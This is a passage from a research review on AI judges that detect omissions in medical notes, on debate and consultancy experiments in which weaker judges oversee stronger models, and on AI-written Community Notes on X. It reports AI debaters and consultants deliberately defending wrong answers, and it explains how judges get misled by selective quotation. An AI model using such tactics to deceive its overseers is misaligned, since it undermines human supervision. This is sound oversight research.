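| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes lacking a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired, added or altered content | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |

If 100 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, the pipeline would flag about 25 of those 100 and 24 of the complete notes, so about half of its flags would be right. The single call would flag 37 incomplete notes and 56 complete ones, so 40% of its flags would be right. The scoring judge with eight runs would flag 8 incomplete notes and 59 complete ones.

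The price difference is less clear than it looks in the table. The pipeline costs $0.14 a note when several notes share one consultation. The single call found 36.9% of omissions by majority vote over three runs. If the $0.046 covers only one run, the vote also costs about $0.14. Single runs found slightly more omissions, 38.6% to 41.0%, with 6.2% to 9.8% false alarms.

The pipeline's flags also take less work to check. A reviewer who receives "clindamycin allergy" can check one line, while a score of 9 means rereading the whole note against the transcript. But the pipeline is poor at detecting invented content, because adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any fact from the list. It needs an ordinary claim checker beside it, whereas the single call detects both kinds of error.

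### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods rarely catch an omission when the note has lost a fact's main statement but still states the fact in full elsewhere. For example, the examination section might no longer mention a positive Murphy's sign (pain on pressing near the gallbladder), while the assessment still cites it in support of the diagnosis. Of the 57 such omissions in the benchmark's main set, the pipeline flagged none and the single call flagged four.

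The pipeline's result comes from a closed check, which tests whether the note contains the fact, and the note does. Fox and colleagues argue that the note is still faulty, because in 90% of these cases the surviving statement is under a different heading from the one where the fact had been. A reader who looks in the examination section won't find it. They suggest checking coverage section by section.

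Many of these cases don't count as failures if the standard is material omissions, because anyone who reads the whole note will usually reach the right conclusion. With those cases excluded, the pipeline still caught only 31% of the remaining omissions, and the single call caught only 44%.

### Objections to the study

The most serious worry is that the test is circular. The benchmark was made by listing facts from each transcript and removing facts on that list, and the pipeline lists facts from the same transcript and looks for them, so we should expect it to work. Fox and colleagues answer that another fact-listing method, with different prompts and a different model, ranked pairs just as well. Their extraction method also recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed for 27 invented consultations.

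These replies show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt or one model, but they don't fully remove the worry. The benchmark's list is unlikely to include facts that models tend to overlook when they read a transcript, so the benchmark can't test whether the pipeline would miss them too. The 646 recovered facts are somewhat reassuring, though the consultations were written for the study.

There is little clinical validation. Fox, the lead author and a physician, read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. He separately graded ten facts that had caused the pipeline to flag a note. At first he considered only one of them critical, but he raised that to six after comparing his grades with the pipeline's and looking at the context. He rated all ten as clinically material,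 so the disagreement was about how serious they were.

More computation explains part of the pipeline's advantage but not all of it. The simple judges had no reasoning budget, while the methods that worked used either many calls or one long call, so the researchers tested the plain scoring judge with reasoning set to high on the 151 held-out pairs. Its score on omissions improved from 0.57 to 0.67. Adding the list of facts as well raised it to 0.70, still below the 0.79 of separate verdicts.

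The same test weakens the case for the single call. With equal reasoning, the plain prompt and the prompt that asked for a list of facts first ranked pairs equally well, at 0.67 each. Nobody checked whether the plain prompt would also have given clean notes a score of exactly 10, which made the other prompt usable. Fox and colleagues present the two methods as independent evidence that the benefit comes from listing facts. The evidence is good for the pipeline, but the single call's benefit may come mainly from the reasoning.

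A better model removed much of the pipeline's advantage in detection, though not its ability to name what is missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, running the plain scoring prompt once with minimal reasoning, still did far better on added or altered content (0.96) than on omissions (0.68). But it caught 19.9% of the omissions with 2.1% false alarms, which no simple judge had managed with the first model. When the researchers flagged every score below 10, as they had for the single call, it caught 44.9% with 9.6% false alarms, a higher detection rate than either recommended method and still within their 10% limit. They caution that this threshold may not work on other notes, but the same is true of the single call. On the held-out pairs, the pipeline with Gemini doing the checking caught 22.1% of omissions and the plain Gemini judge caught 16.5%, both with 2.1% false alarms.

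People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues ran no human comparison, but they cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted errors. Another study they cite found that clinicians with the source document beside them caught about half of the omissions. The tasks differ too much to rank people against models. The studies suggest that people miss many errors of both kinds, while a judge's excellent results on false statements may mislead users about how well it checks the whole note.

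### The same judges on real scribe notes

Fox and colleagues also ran three judges on 261 notes that commercial scribes had written. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of them and had found nothing wrong with the other 174. With thresholds unchanged, the results were very different from those on the benchmark:

| Judge | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Notes with no finding flagged |
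|---|---|---|
| Score, eight runs | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The benchmark's notes lack exactly one fact by design, while real notes are less complete throughout. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note, compared with 1.1 per benchmark note. The single call gave a 10 to only 56% of the supposedly sound real notes, compared with more than 90% of the clean benchmark notes. The panel may have missed some omissions, so some of these flags may be right and the false-alarm rates are upper limits.

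With a threshold chosen on these real notes, the single call caught 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms, about as many omissions as the simple scoring judge caught, with half the false alarms. Choosing a threshold on the same notes used to test it tends to overstate performance. False alarms at the original threshold ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products, so a hospital would need checked notes from its own scribe to set a threshold.

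The pipeline's explanations were more reliable than its rates. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission. In 34 of those 45, it named a fact that matched the panel's finding, according to a rough comparison of the wording.

### When there is no transcript to list from

All of this depends on a source that contains every fact the note could need. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested reviewers without one. They gave models answer keys that listed the words fitting a given meaning. In some of the keys, they had planted errors by adding two wrong words or removing two right ones. Qwen2.5 14B named 86% of the wrong words but only 15% of the missing ones. The 72B version found 37.5% of the missing words but also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each key that had no planted error.

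The paper gives a general reason for the difference. A reviewer who can always tell whether a given word belongs in the key will find every wrong word by checking the ones that are there. But if a right word is missing and the reviewer never thinks of it, the key looks the same to them as a complete one. They may notice some omissions, but they can't be sure they have found them all unless they know all the candidates or at least how many words the key should have. This is true of both human and model reviewers.

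But a complete list of candidates is not enough by itself. In another test, Chen and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 all 15 candidate words and a simple rule for choosing among them, such as whether a word contains a double letter. The model named missing words 64% of the time when there were any, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the keys that needed none, and the difference could be due to chance. In a related task, where the same model had to write out the words that fit the rule, its F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.98 when it could reason first. Like the medical judges, it did well once it could go through the candidates one at a time.

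Open-ended medical advice has no such list. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models as judges of whether chatbot answers to patients' questions left out something important, and compared their judgments with clinicians'. The judges' AUC-ROC was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is random guessing. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Examples and more detailed instructions affected the judges much as they did in Composo's study. In one case, they raised Llama 3.3's detection rate from 27% to 68%, but its score for separating complete from incomplete answers went from 0.65 to 0.64.

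When the judge and the clinician both considered an answer incomplete, they often identified different gaps. A model compared their explanations and found the same main concern in only 24.6% of these cases and no overlap in 30.2%. In an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician noted a missing warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged a missing list of symptoms and conditions that should stop the exercise. The most common false alarm was a gap that the clinician considered inessential.

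DeLucia and colleagues also tried a checklist, which makes their study a fairly direct test of listing facts without a source. For one set of 540 answers, the judge had to work out what a complete answer should contain from only the question and two similar examples, then check for each item. All three models scored 0.50 or 0.51, no better than guessing. On a second set, where clinicians had written the checklists, scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. That comparison is partly circular, because the correct verdicts came from another model applying the same checklists. But the low scores on the first set show that checking an answer against a list does little to find gaps if the list is wrong.

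Political claims fall between the two. In TRACER's tests, PolitiFact's article served as something like a transcript. For a new claim about unemployment, a critic could list the facts in the official statistical release and check which ones the politician left out. It would probably find the number of discouraged workers, but it would miss any relevant fact that isn't in the release.

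## Debates judged by people and by weaker models

The judges of medical notes had the whole transcript, but in the best-known debate experiments the judge never sees the source and learns about it only from what the debaters quote. These experiments therefore test fairly directly whether an opponent gets missing evidence to the judge. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer, right or wrong. Someone reading a press release is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy, except that the judge can ask questions.

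### Stories that the judge couldn't read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories and to judge one another's arguments. A session went like this:

1. Two debaters read the story, which had about 28,000 characters on average. The judge did not.
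2. The judge saw a question with two answers, one right and one wrong, and said how likely each seemed. Since the stories were fiction, nearly everyone started close to 50:50.
3. Each debater defended one answer in up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so nobody could invent one.
4. The judge revised the probabilities, commented, and either asked for another round or stopped.

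In consultancy, one person had the space of both debaters and defended an answer picked at random. Judges in both conditions earned a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they prolonged the session. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who reaches 90% after two extensions scores about −0.25, while one who ends up giving the right answer only 5% scores below −4. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges in consultancy would have scored better on average by declaring a tie before hearing anything.

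Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Omissions help explain the difference. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%), but they chose what to reveal. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, about 13 of 25, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could have quoted it.

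In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts (about 11 of 24), the honest debater had also left important evidence unused, despite having the whole story and good reason to search it. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement.

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. An opponent adds little if the author can't mislead anyone, and GPT-4 lied so badly that judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). It also quoted little and repeated its quotations.

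A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a scoring model picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and at most 900 words, so neither format gave the judge more to read.

| What the judge had | People | Model judge |
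|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | about 89% or more | 92.5% |

The 89% comes from an earlier study with somewhat harder questions. Even so, people who had read only a debate did nearly as well as those who had read the story. The errors resembled those in the earlier experiment. In consultancy, judges erred most often because they failed to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In debate, the most common cause of error was that the honest side chose its quotations poorly.

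Khan and colleagues also varied how strongly they selected for persuasive arguments. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Selection helped a lone consultant most when it was arguing for the wrong answer, but in debates it helped the side with the right answer more.

All this depends on the quotation tool. The researchers point out that without it, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out.

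### When nothing is hidden from the judge

The advantage shrinks when the judge already has the material. In 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges could skim the story under a time limit, and debates of one or two turns didn't help them. The short debates may partly explain this result, since the experiments differed from those that found an advantage in both debate length and access to the story.

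Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones, including on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate generally beat consultancy. But according to a later summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate didn't reliably beat a judge answering alone on the tasks without hidden information, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

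Debate in the story experiments helped partly by giving the judge context. With debate, Khan's model judge scored 28 points higher than with no help, which is more than half the gap between guessing and reading the story. Some of that gain must come from seeing relevant passages, and some from hearing two sides argue about them. Consultancy also gave the judge passages but added only 6 points, so passages selected by one side helped little. An experiment that gave the judge both sides' quotations without the arguments would show how much the arguing contributes.

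This is encouraging for using debate to expose half-truths, because a reader who has never heard of discouraged workers is in the position where debate helped most, but less so for designs like RADAR's, where the judge reads the same passages as the debaters.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Many people already have views on masks and vaccines, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite, and the judges could question it over three rounds. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

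| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Its lead over consultancy was 15 points for the mainstream group and under 5 for the sceptics, though the lead among sceptics could be due to chance. The groups differed mainly in how they responded to a lone adviser. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates. The latest version of the paper adds human judgments of climate claims and puts debate's lead at 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

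The average for consultancy combines sessions with honest and dishonest advisers. In the paper's breakdown by adviser, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was defending the truth, and in about 37% when it wasn't. Debate's figure was 70%, so a reader with an honest adviser would have been better off without the opponent, who lowered accuracy by about 14 points. RADAR showed the same loss on true claims.

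Whether debate is worth that price depends on how often the lone adviser is honest. If h is the share of honest advisers, consultancy gives an accuracy of

84h + 37(1 − h)

which equals debate's 70 when h is about 0.7. If more than about 70% of advisers were honest, people would do better without the opponent. This is a rough figure, since people who knew that most advisers were honest would trust them more, which would change both numbers. But it shows why the usual 50:50 design flatters debate as a tool for everyday texts, most of which probably aren't trying to mislead. Researchers chose that design for another purpose. Kenton and colleagues, in an online discussion of their results, said they cared about the judge's answer because it stands for the feedback a model would receive in training.

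In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a larger test with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the statements differ on whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only explored the idea. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words. It knew more than the judges but had no hidden source. Each person judged one case.

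Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 right answers among 92 people), while consultancy barely changed it, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because the group started below chance and people who changed their answers at random would also have moved towards 50%. The final 9-point gap between debate and consultancy could be due to chance in groups of this size.

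Other results in the study point the same way, though. Three further groups read debates before answering, and their accuracy was 54%, 58% and 63%. The group that scored 58% answered a new question on the same subject, so some of what they learned may have carried over, although their result wasn't significantly better than guessing. Of the people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the groups the researchers pooled for this analysis.

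### Model judges and panels of judges

The same debates did much less for models. These are the results for five commercial models that judged without any instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant. None of the three small open models improved, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 47.5%, no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that also judged consultancies, did no better with debate than with consultancy.

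Carro and colleagues suggest that their model judges probably knew most of the facts from training, so a debate added little to what they knew. This fits the story experiments, where Khan's judges couldn't have known the answers and had much more to gain. It doesn't explain why Rahman's GPT-4o judges did better with debate than with consultancy on claims about COVID-19, a subject that must also have been in their training data. Instructing these judges to answer as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs raised their accuracy after debate from about 70% to 78.5%.

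Developers might hope to make up for one judge's weaknesses by using several. Carro's team told some judges to hold a true general view of the subject and others a false one, then had panels of three or seven discuss each debate. Some panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed five models with different invented personalities. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed sides during the discussion, for panels that didn't have to agree:

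| Panel | Minority with the true view | Minority with the false view |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

On the uniform panels, a minority that was right gave way more often than one that was wrong, even though the judges who were right had started out more confident. The pattern reversed on mixed panels, and the reversal was clear on those with seven judges. The experiment can't show whether the different models or the different personalities caused this. The false view may also have been harder for a judge to give up than the true one, for reasons unrelated to argument.

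Making three copies of a model reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion didn't help people either. Those who talked a debate over in small groups were right 63% of the time before the conversation and 62% after it. Combining people's separate answers by vote worked better, with accuracy rising from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. For several opinions on whether an omission matters, it is therefore probably better to collect the verdicts separately and count them.

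### One critique or a full debate?

In the experiments described so far, each side had to defend its answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, used a critic that, like RADAR's Scientist, could agree. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether the solution is right and explains why. The two may then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model from the same company decides whether to accept the solution. This judge sees the full problem and solution.

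In an earlier design, Elasky and Nakasako had two models each propose a solution and argue for it. When both solutions to a coding problem were wrong, the judge reached the right verdict only 11% of the time, compared with 62% in consultancy. The judge apparently treated the presence of two confident opponents as evidence that one of them had to be right. A critic that can reject a solution without defending an alternative avoids this problem.

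The table gives macro-F1 for eight combinations of models and tasks. In the fourth column, the proposer argues for its solution unopposed. In the last column, the judge sees only the solution.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Full debate | One critique | Consultancy | Solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 90.6 | 89.6 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 61.5 | 62.1 |
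| Code, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 83.3 | 84.6 | 69.2 | 66.1 |
| Code, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 79.1 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 73.9 | 75.2 | 74.1 | 72.9 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 69.0 | 70.9 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| Maths, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 74.6 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 57.5 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 |

The first five rows show the original study's results, from May 2026. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three of the five pairings and made no real difference on the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair on code fell to about 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, so 7 to 16 points is a more realistic range.

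The maths results, which the researchers added in June, appear to bring the number of successes to five out of eight, but that count depends on the baseline. In maths, a proposer who keeps arguing makes the judge worse, because the judge starts to agree with wrong solutions. The gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy, but it did just as well when it saw only the solution. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate helped in four cases.

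Where debate worked, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting more of the right ones, which rarely happened in the political and medical experiments. The freedom to agree may be part of the reason, but objections are also easier to settle in code and logic puzzles. For example, a critic can name a test case on which the program fails, and the judge can work through it.

This also qualifies the idea that debate mainly supplies context. The judge already had everything it needed to find the failing case, but hadn't done the reasoning. A critic can therefore help by doing some of that reasoning for the judge, as well as by adding new facts.

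Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two code pairings that failed, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of trusting it. In a sample of correct verdicts that the researchers read, the successful judges had nearly always worked through the problem themselves. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its verdicts on code without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

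Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the study can't show which one matters more. Checking also doesn't seem to protect a judge from a bad critic. The larger Qwen judge checked almost every time in the code sample, yet its recall, roughly the share of cases it judges correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is due to critics being wrong on the harder problems. The researchers suspect that judges often accept the critic's opinion without really evaluating it. Using two models from the same family may make this worse, since they are likely to miss similar errors.

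Rebuttals added nothing measurable. A single critique scored within two points of the full debate in seven of the eight rows and five points better in the eighth. For this kind of task, one critique is the better design because it gives the same result without the later turns. Adding more advocacy instead isn't a good alternative. For the larger Qwen pair on code, two consultants arguing for the solution didn't do significantly better than one.

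A commenter who had worked on adversarial debate objected that this setup is just a grader with extra steps. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn how debate holds up against models that are trying to win, but it matters less if the aim is to learn whether a critic improves a verdict. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 could favour debate merely because consultancy makes judges say yes more often. The researchers recalculated with balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, and the five gains over consultancy remained, at 6 to 14 points.

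Rebuttals may still be worth having when the critic isn't free to agree. In Michael's debates, one of the two opening statements always defended a wrong answer, and judges who decided after hearing only those statements made avoidable mistakes. With an omission, the need for a reply probably depends on what is in dispute. If the critic quotes the number of discouraged workers from an official table, the author can hardly deny it. But the author might have a good reason to think the number doesn't change the conclusion, and a judge who hears only the critique won't learn that reason.

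### No debates about long texts

All of these judges assessed something short. They chose between two answers to a question, rated a one-sentence claim, or accepted or rejected a solution to a programming, maths or logic problem. There seems to be no published experiment in which models debate whether a long answer, article or report leaves out something material. Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether their results carry over to less clear-cut tasks, and plan to test some next.

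Besides the difference in length, debaters given a question with two answers can tell from it which facts matter, whereas the critic of an article has to work that out first. Most of the debates above also guarantee that exactly one side is right, so their results can't show how often a critic would persuade a judge that a complete text is missing something.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with Composo's medical notes, which come in pairs, one with a known gap and one without. Two models would read the transcript, and one would defend the note while the other looked for omissions. The judge would see the note and any quotations but not the transcript. Half of the notes would be complete, and the critic could say so. Researchers would then compare the detection and false-alarm rates for verdicts based on the debate, on a single critique, and on the note alone.

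## AI-written context notes on social media posts

Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter), already puts critiques of everyday texts before human judges on a far larger scale than any experiment. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system began as a pilot in January 2021, and X officially allowed AI programs to write notes in September 2025. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems.

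### How a note reaches a post

A note goes through four steps:

1. Propose. A writer picks a post, says whether it is misleading and in what way, and writes a short note, usually with links to sources.
2. Rate. Contributors mark the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). They can tick reasons, such as "good sources", "missing key points" or "note not needed".
3. Score. A program estimates how much approval the note gets from people of different viewpoints.
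4. Display. If the score is high enough, everyone sees the note under the post. If it is very low, the note gets the status "not helpful". All other notes wait for more ratings, and only contributors see them.

The scoring program predicts each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

where μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's slant. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's score. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, describe it as higher when raters with diverse viewpoints find the note helpful. The program chooses the values that best reproduce all past ratings, so nobody has to tell it who is on the left or the right. X's published rules have set the basic threshold for display at iₙ = 0.40, though the full system adds further models and checks.

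In an invented example, μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for every rater, and each rater has a viewpoint of either −1 or +1. Note A averages 0.8 in both groups, so its score is 0.5 and its slant is 0. Note B averages 1.0 among the −1 raters and 0.2 among the +1 raters, so its score is 0.3 and its slant is −0.4. If 90 of note B's 100 raters are in the −1 group, its average rating is 0.92, which would beat note A in a simple vote, but only note A's score passes the threshold.

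The program also pulls every score towards zero with a fixed penalty. As Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain, a note with few ratings doesn't have enough data to overcome it. In simplified form, a note with n ratings that average d above the baseline gets a score of

d·n / (n + k)

where k is the strength of the penalty. If d is 0.6 and k is 5, the score is 0.30 after five ratings and 0.48 after twenty. In practice a note needs about ten ratings before X displays it.

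### What the filter holds back

In most of the experiments on political claims and medical notes, a critic that found more omissions also raised more false alarms. Community Notes lets critics object to anything and relies on raters to reject bad objections. A nitpick about an opponent's post will usually please only one side, so it fails. Raters can also say that a note is accurate but unnecessary.

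*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street, covers all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed just under 10% of them, and about 4% received the status "not helpful". Most of the rest were still waiting for ratings. The filter is strict, but it blocks notes mainly by leaving them undecided, so an undisplayed note isn't necessarily a false alarm.

Some of the waiting notes already have plenty of ratings. X holds a note back if early ratings split sharply along political lines, even if most raters like it. This probably makes the system weak against political half-truths. A note about discouraged workers under the unemployment claim would be true and material, but many of the politician's supporters might rate it as not needed. R Street found that X displayed 5.7% of human-written notes on politics, compared with 8.9% of all human-written notes.

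The filter also takes time. Among notes that received a verdict, half waited more than about six hours and a tenth waited nearly two days. By then many people have seen the post. The delay matters because notes have an effect once they appear. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note.

Nobody can calculate a detection rate for Community Notes, because there is no list of all the misleading posts on X.

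### Opening the system to AI writers

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how X lets outside developers run AI writers. They work on the Community Notes team, so they are assessing their own system. A new AI writer first submits 50 trial notes, which programs test for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. After that, its daily quota depends on its hit rate:

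hit rate = (helpful notes − "not helpful" notes) / all notes

An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit the maximum of 500. Human writers have a hit rate of only about 1.4% on notes with enough ratings to judge, which would allow an AI writer about five notes a day. The quota gives developers a reason to leave out nitpicks.

Human writers can submit a note saying that a post is not misleading, and they did so in about 18% of their notes. The interface for AI writers lacks this option. An AI writer that finds nothing wrong with a post therefore submits no note, and raters never read an AI-written defence of a post.

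The AI share of displayed notes grew quickly. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) put it at between 5% and 10% a day in the autumn of 2025. According to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, it averaged 11% in December and about 18% in early January. Indicator also reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In the most recent figures, from Miller and colleagues for June 2026, X's own program, the Community Writer, alone wrote 52% of displayed notes, and 59% of the posts with a displayed note had at least one by an AI writer.

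In May, Indicator described the people behind the AI accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. By October, X itself was running the six AI writers that dominate the system, according to *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026). The company therefore writes about half of the notes readers see, although volunteers still decide which ones appear.

### How X's own writer chooses its posts

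The Community Writer discards almost everything it considers. In June 2026 its largest source of posts, which includes posts that a single user has questioned, contained 682,889 posts:

| Stage | Posts left |
|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 682,889 |
| A small model thinks a note could succeed | 116,649 |
| A language model researches the post and drafts a note | 76,787 |
| Other models approve the draft and the program submits it | 8,981 |
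| X displays the note | 946 |

About one post in 720 received a displayed note from this source. The program checks the ratings of its submitted notes every minute and deletes those that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. As a result, its notes received 22% of all ratings but made up more than half of the displayed notes.

This selectiveness means that the system misses some posts where a note could succeed. The large feed included 73% of the posts on which a human-written note succeeded, and only 56% were left after the first screening model. Human writers can write about any post, and 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal.

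Miller and colleagues conclude that AI notes add to human ones rather than replace them, because the daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Their figures suggest this may not be so. For every 100 notes that X displayed before it admitted AI writers, it displayed 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, it wrote about 97, which is more than the whole increase. Everyone else, including the other AI writers, wrote about 89, so human-written displayed notes would then have fallen by at least a tenth, though human contributors may have been leaving for other reasons.

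In February 2026, X added collaborative notes, where its model Grok drafts a note and contributors suggest changes. De and colleagues found that these notes were displayed less often than notes written by people alone or by AI writers alone, and that too few people took part.

### A field test on the same posts

Li and Bakker built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It collected posts that users had flagged and used Grok-4-fast to search the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini then screened out posts that weren't worth a note, 29% because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and another 7% for lack of evidence. It wrote a note for each remaining post, and each note had to pass checks on links, length and opinionated wording.

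The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on only about half of those posts. Altogether, 42,521 raters gave these notes 108,169 ratings.

X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but the two groups didn't have the same chance of being displayed. The AI writer received a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas a person could write a note at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the scoring program holds back notes with few ratings.

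Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. They first compared individual ratings, adjusting for each rater's viewpoint and generosity. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The gap was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. AI notes therefore did at least as well as human notes with every group, but most of their advantage came from neutral and left-leaning raters.

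The second method used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. Li and Bakker reran the scoring program on these 13,721 ratings. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant lead. Only a tiny share of either would have been displayed, because the method excluded most of each note's ratings.

Their other checks were less favourable to the AI notes. Among notes written within an hour of each other, X had displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones. When they compared X's original scores for AI and human notes on the same post, counting every post equally, the AI note scored higher 46% of the time. Overall, the study shows that a fairly simple AI writer can match the people who write on the same posts, but the evidence that it beats them depends on the method of comparison.

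### Why other figures look better for AI

R Street's comparison favours AI much more strongly. X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 AI-written notes in the data, compared with 8.9% of the human-written notes.

The two studies differ mainly in the posts they compare:

| Comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All notes (R Street) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| One AI writer, same set of posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
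| The same, notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| The same, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

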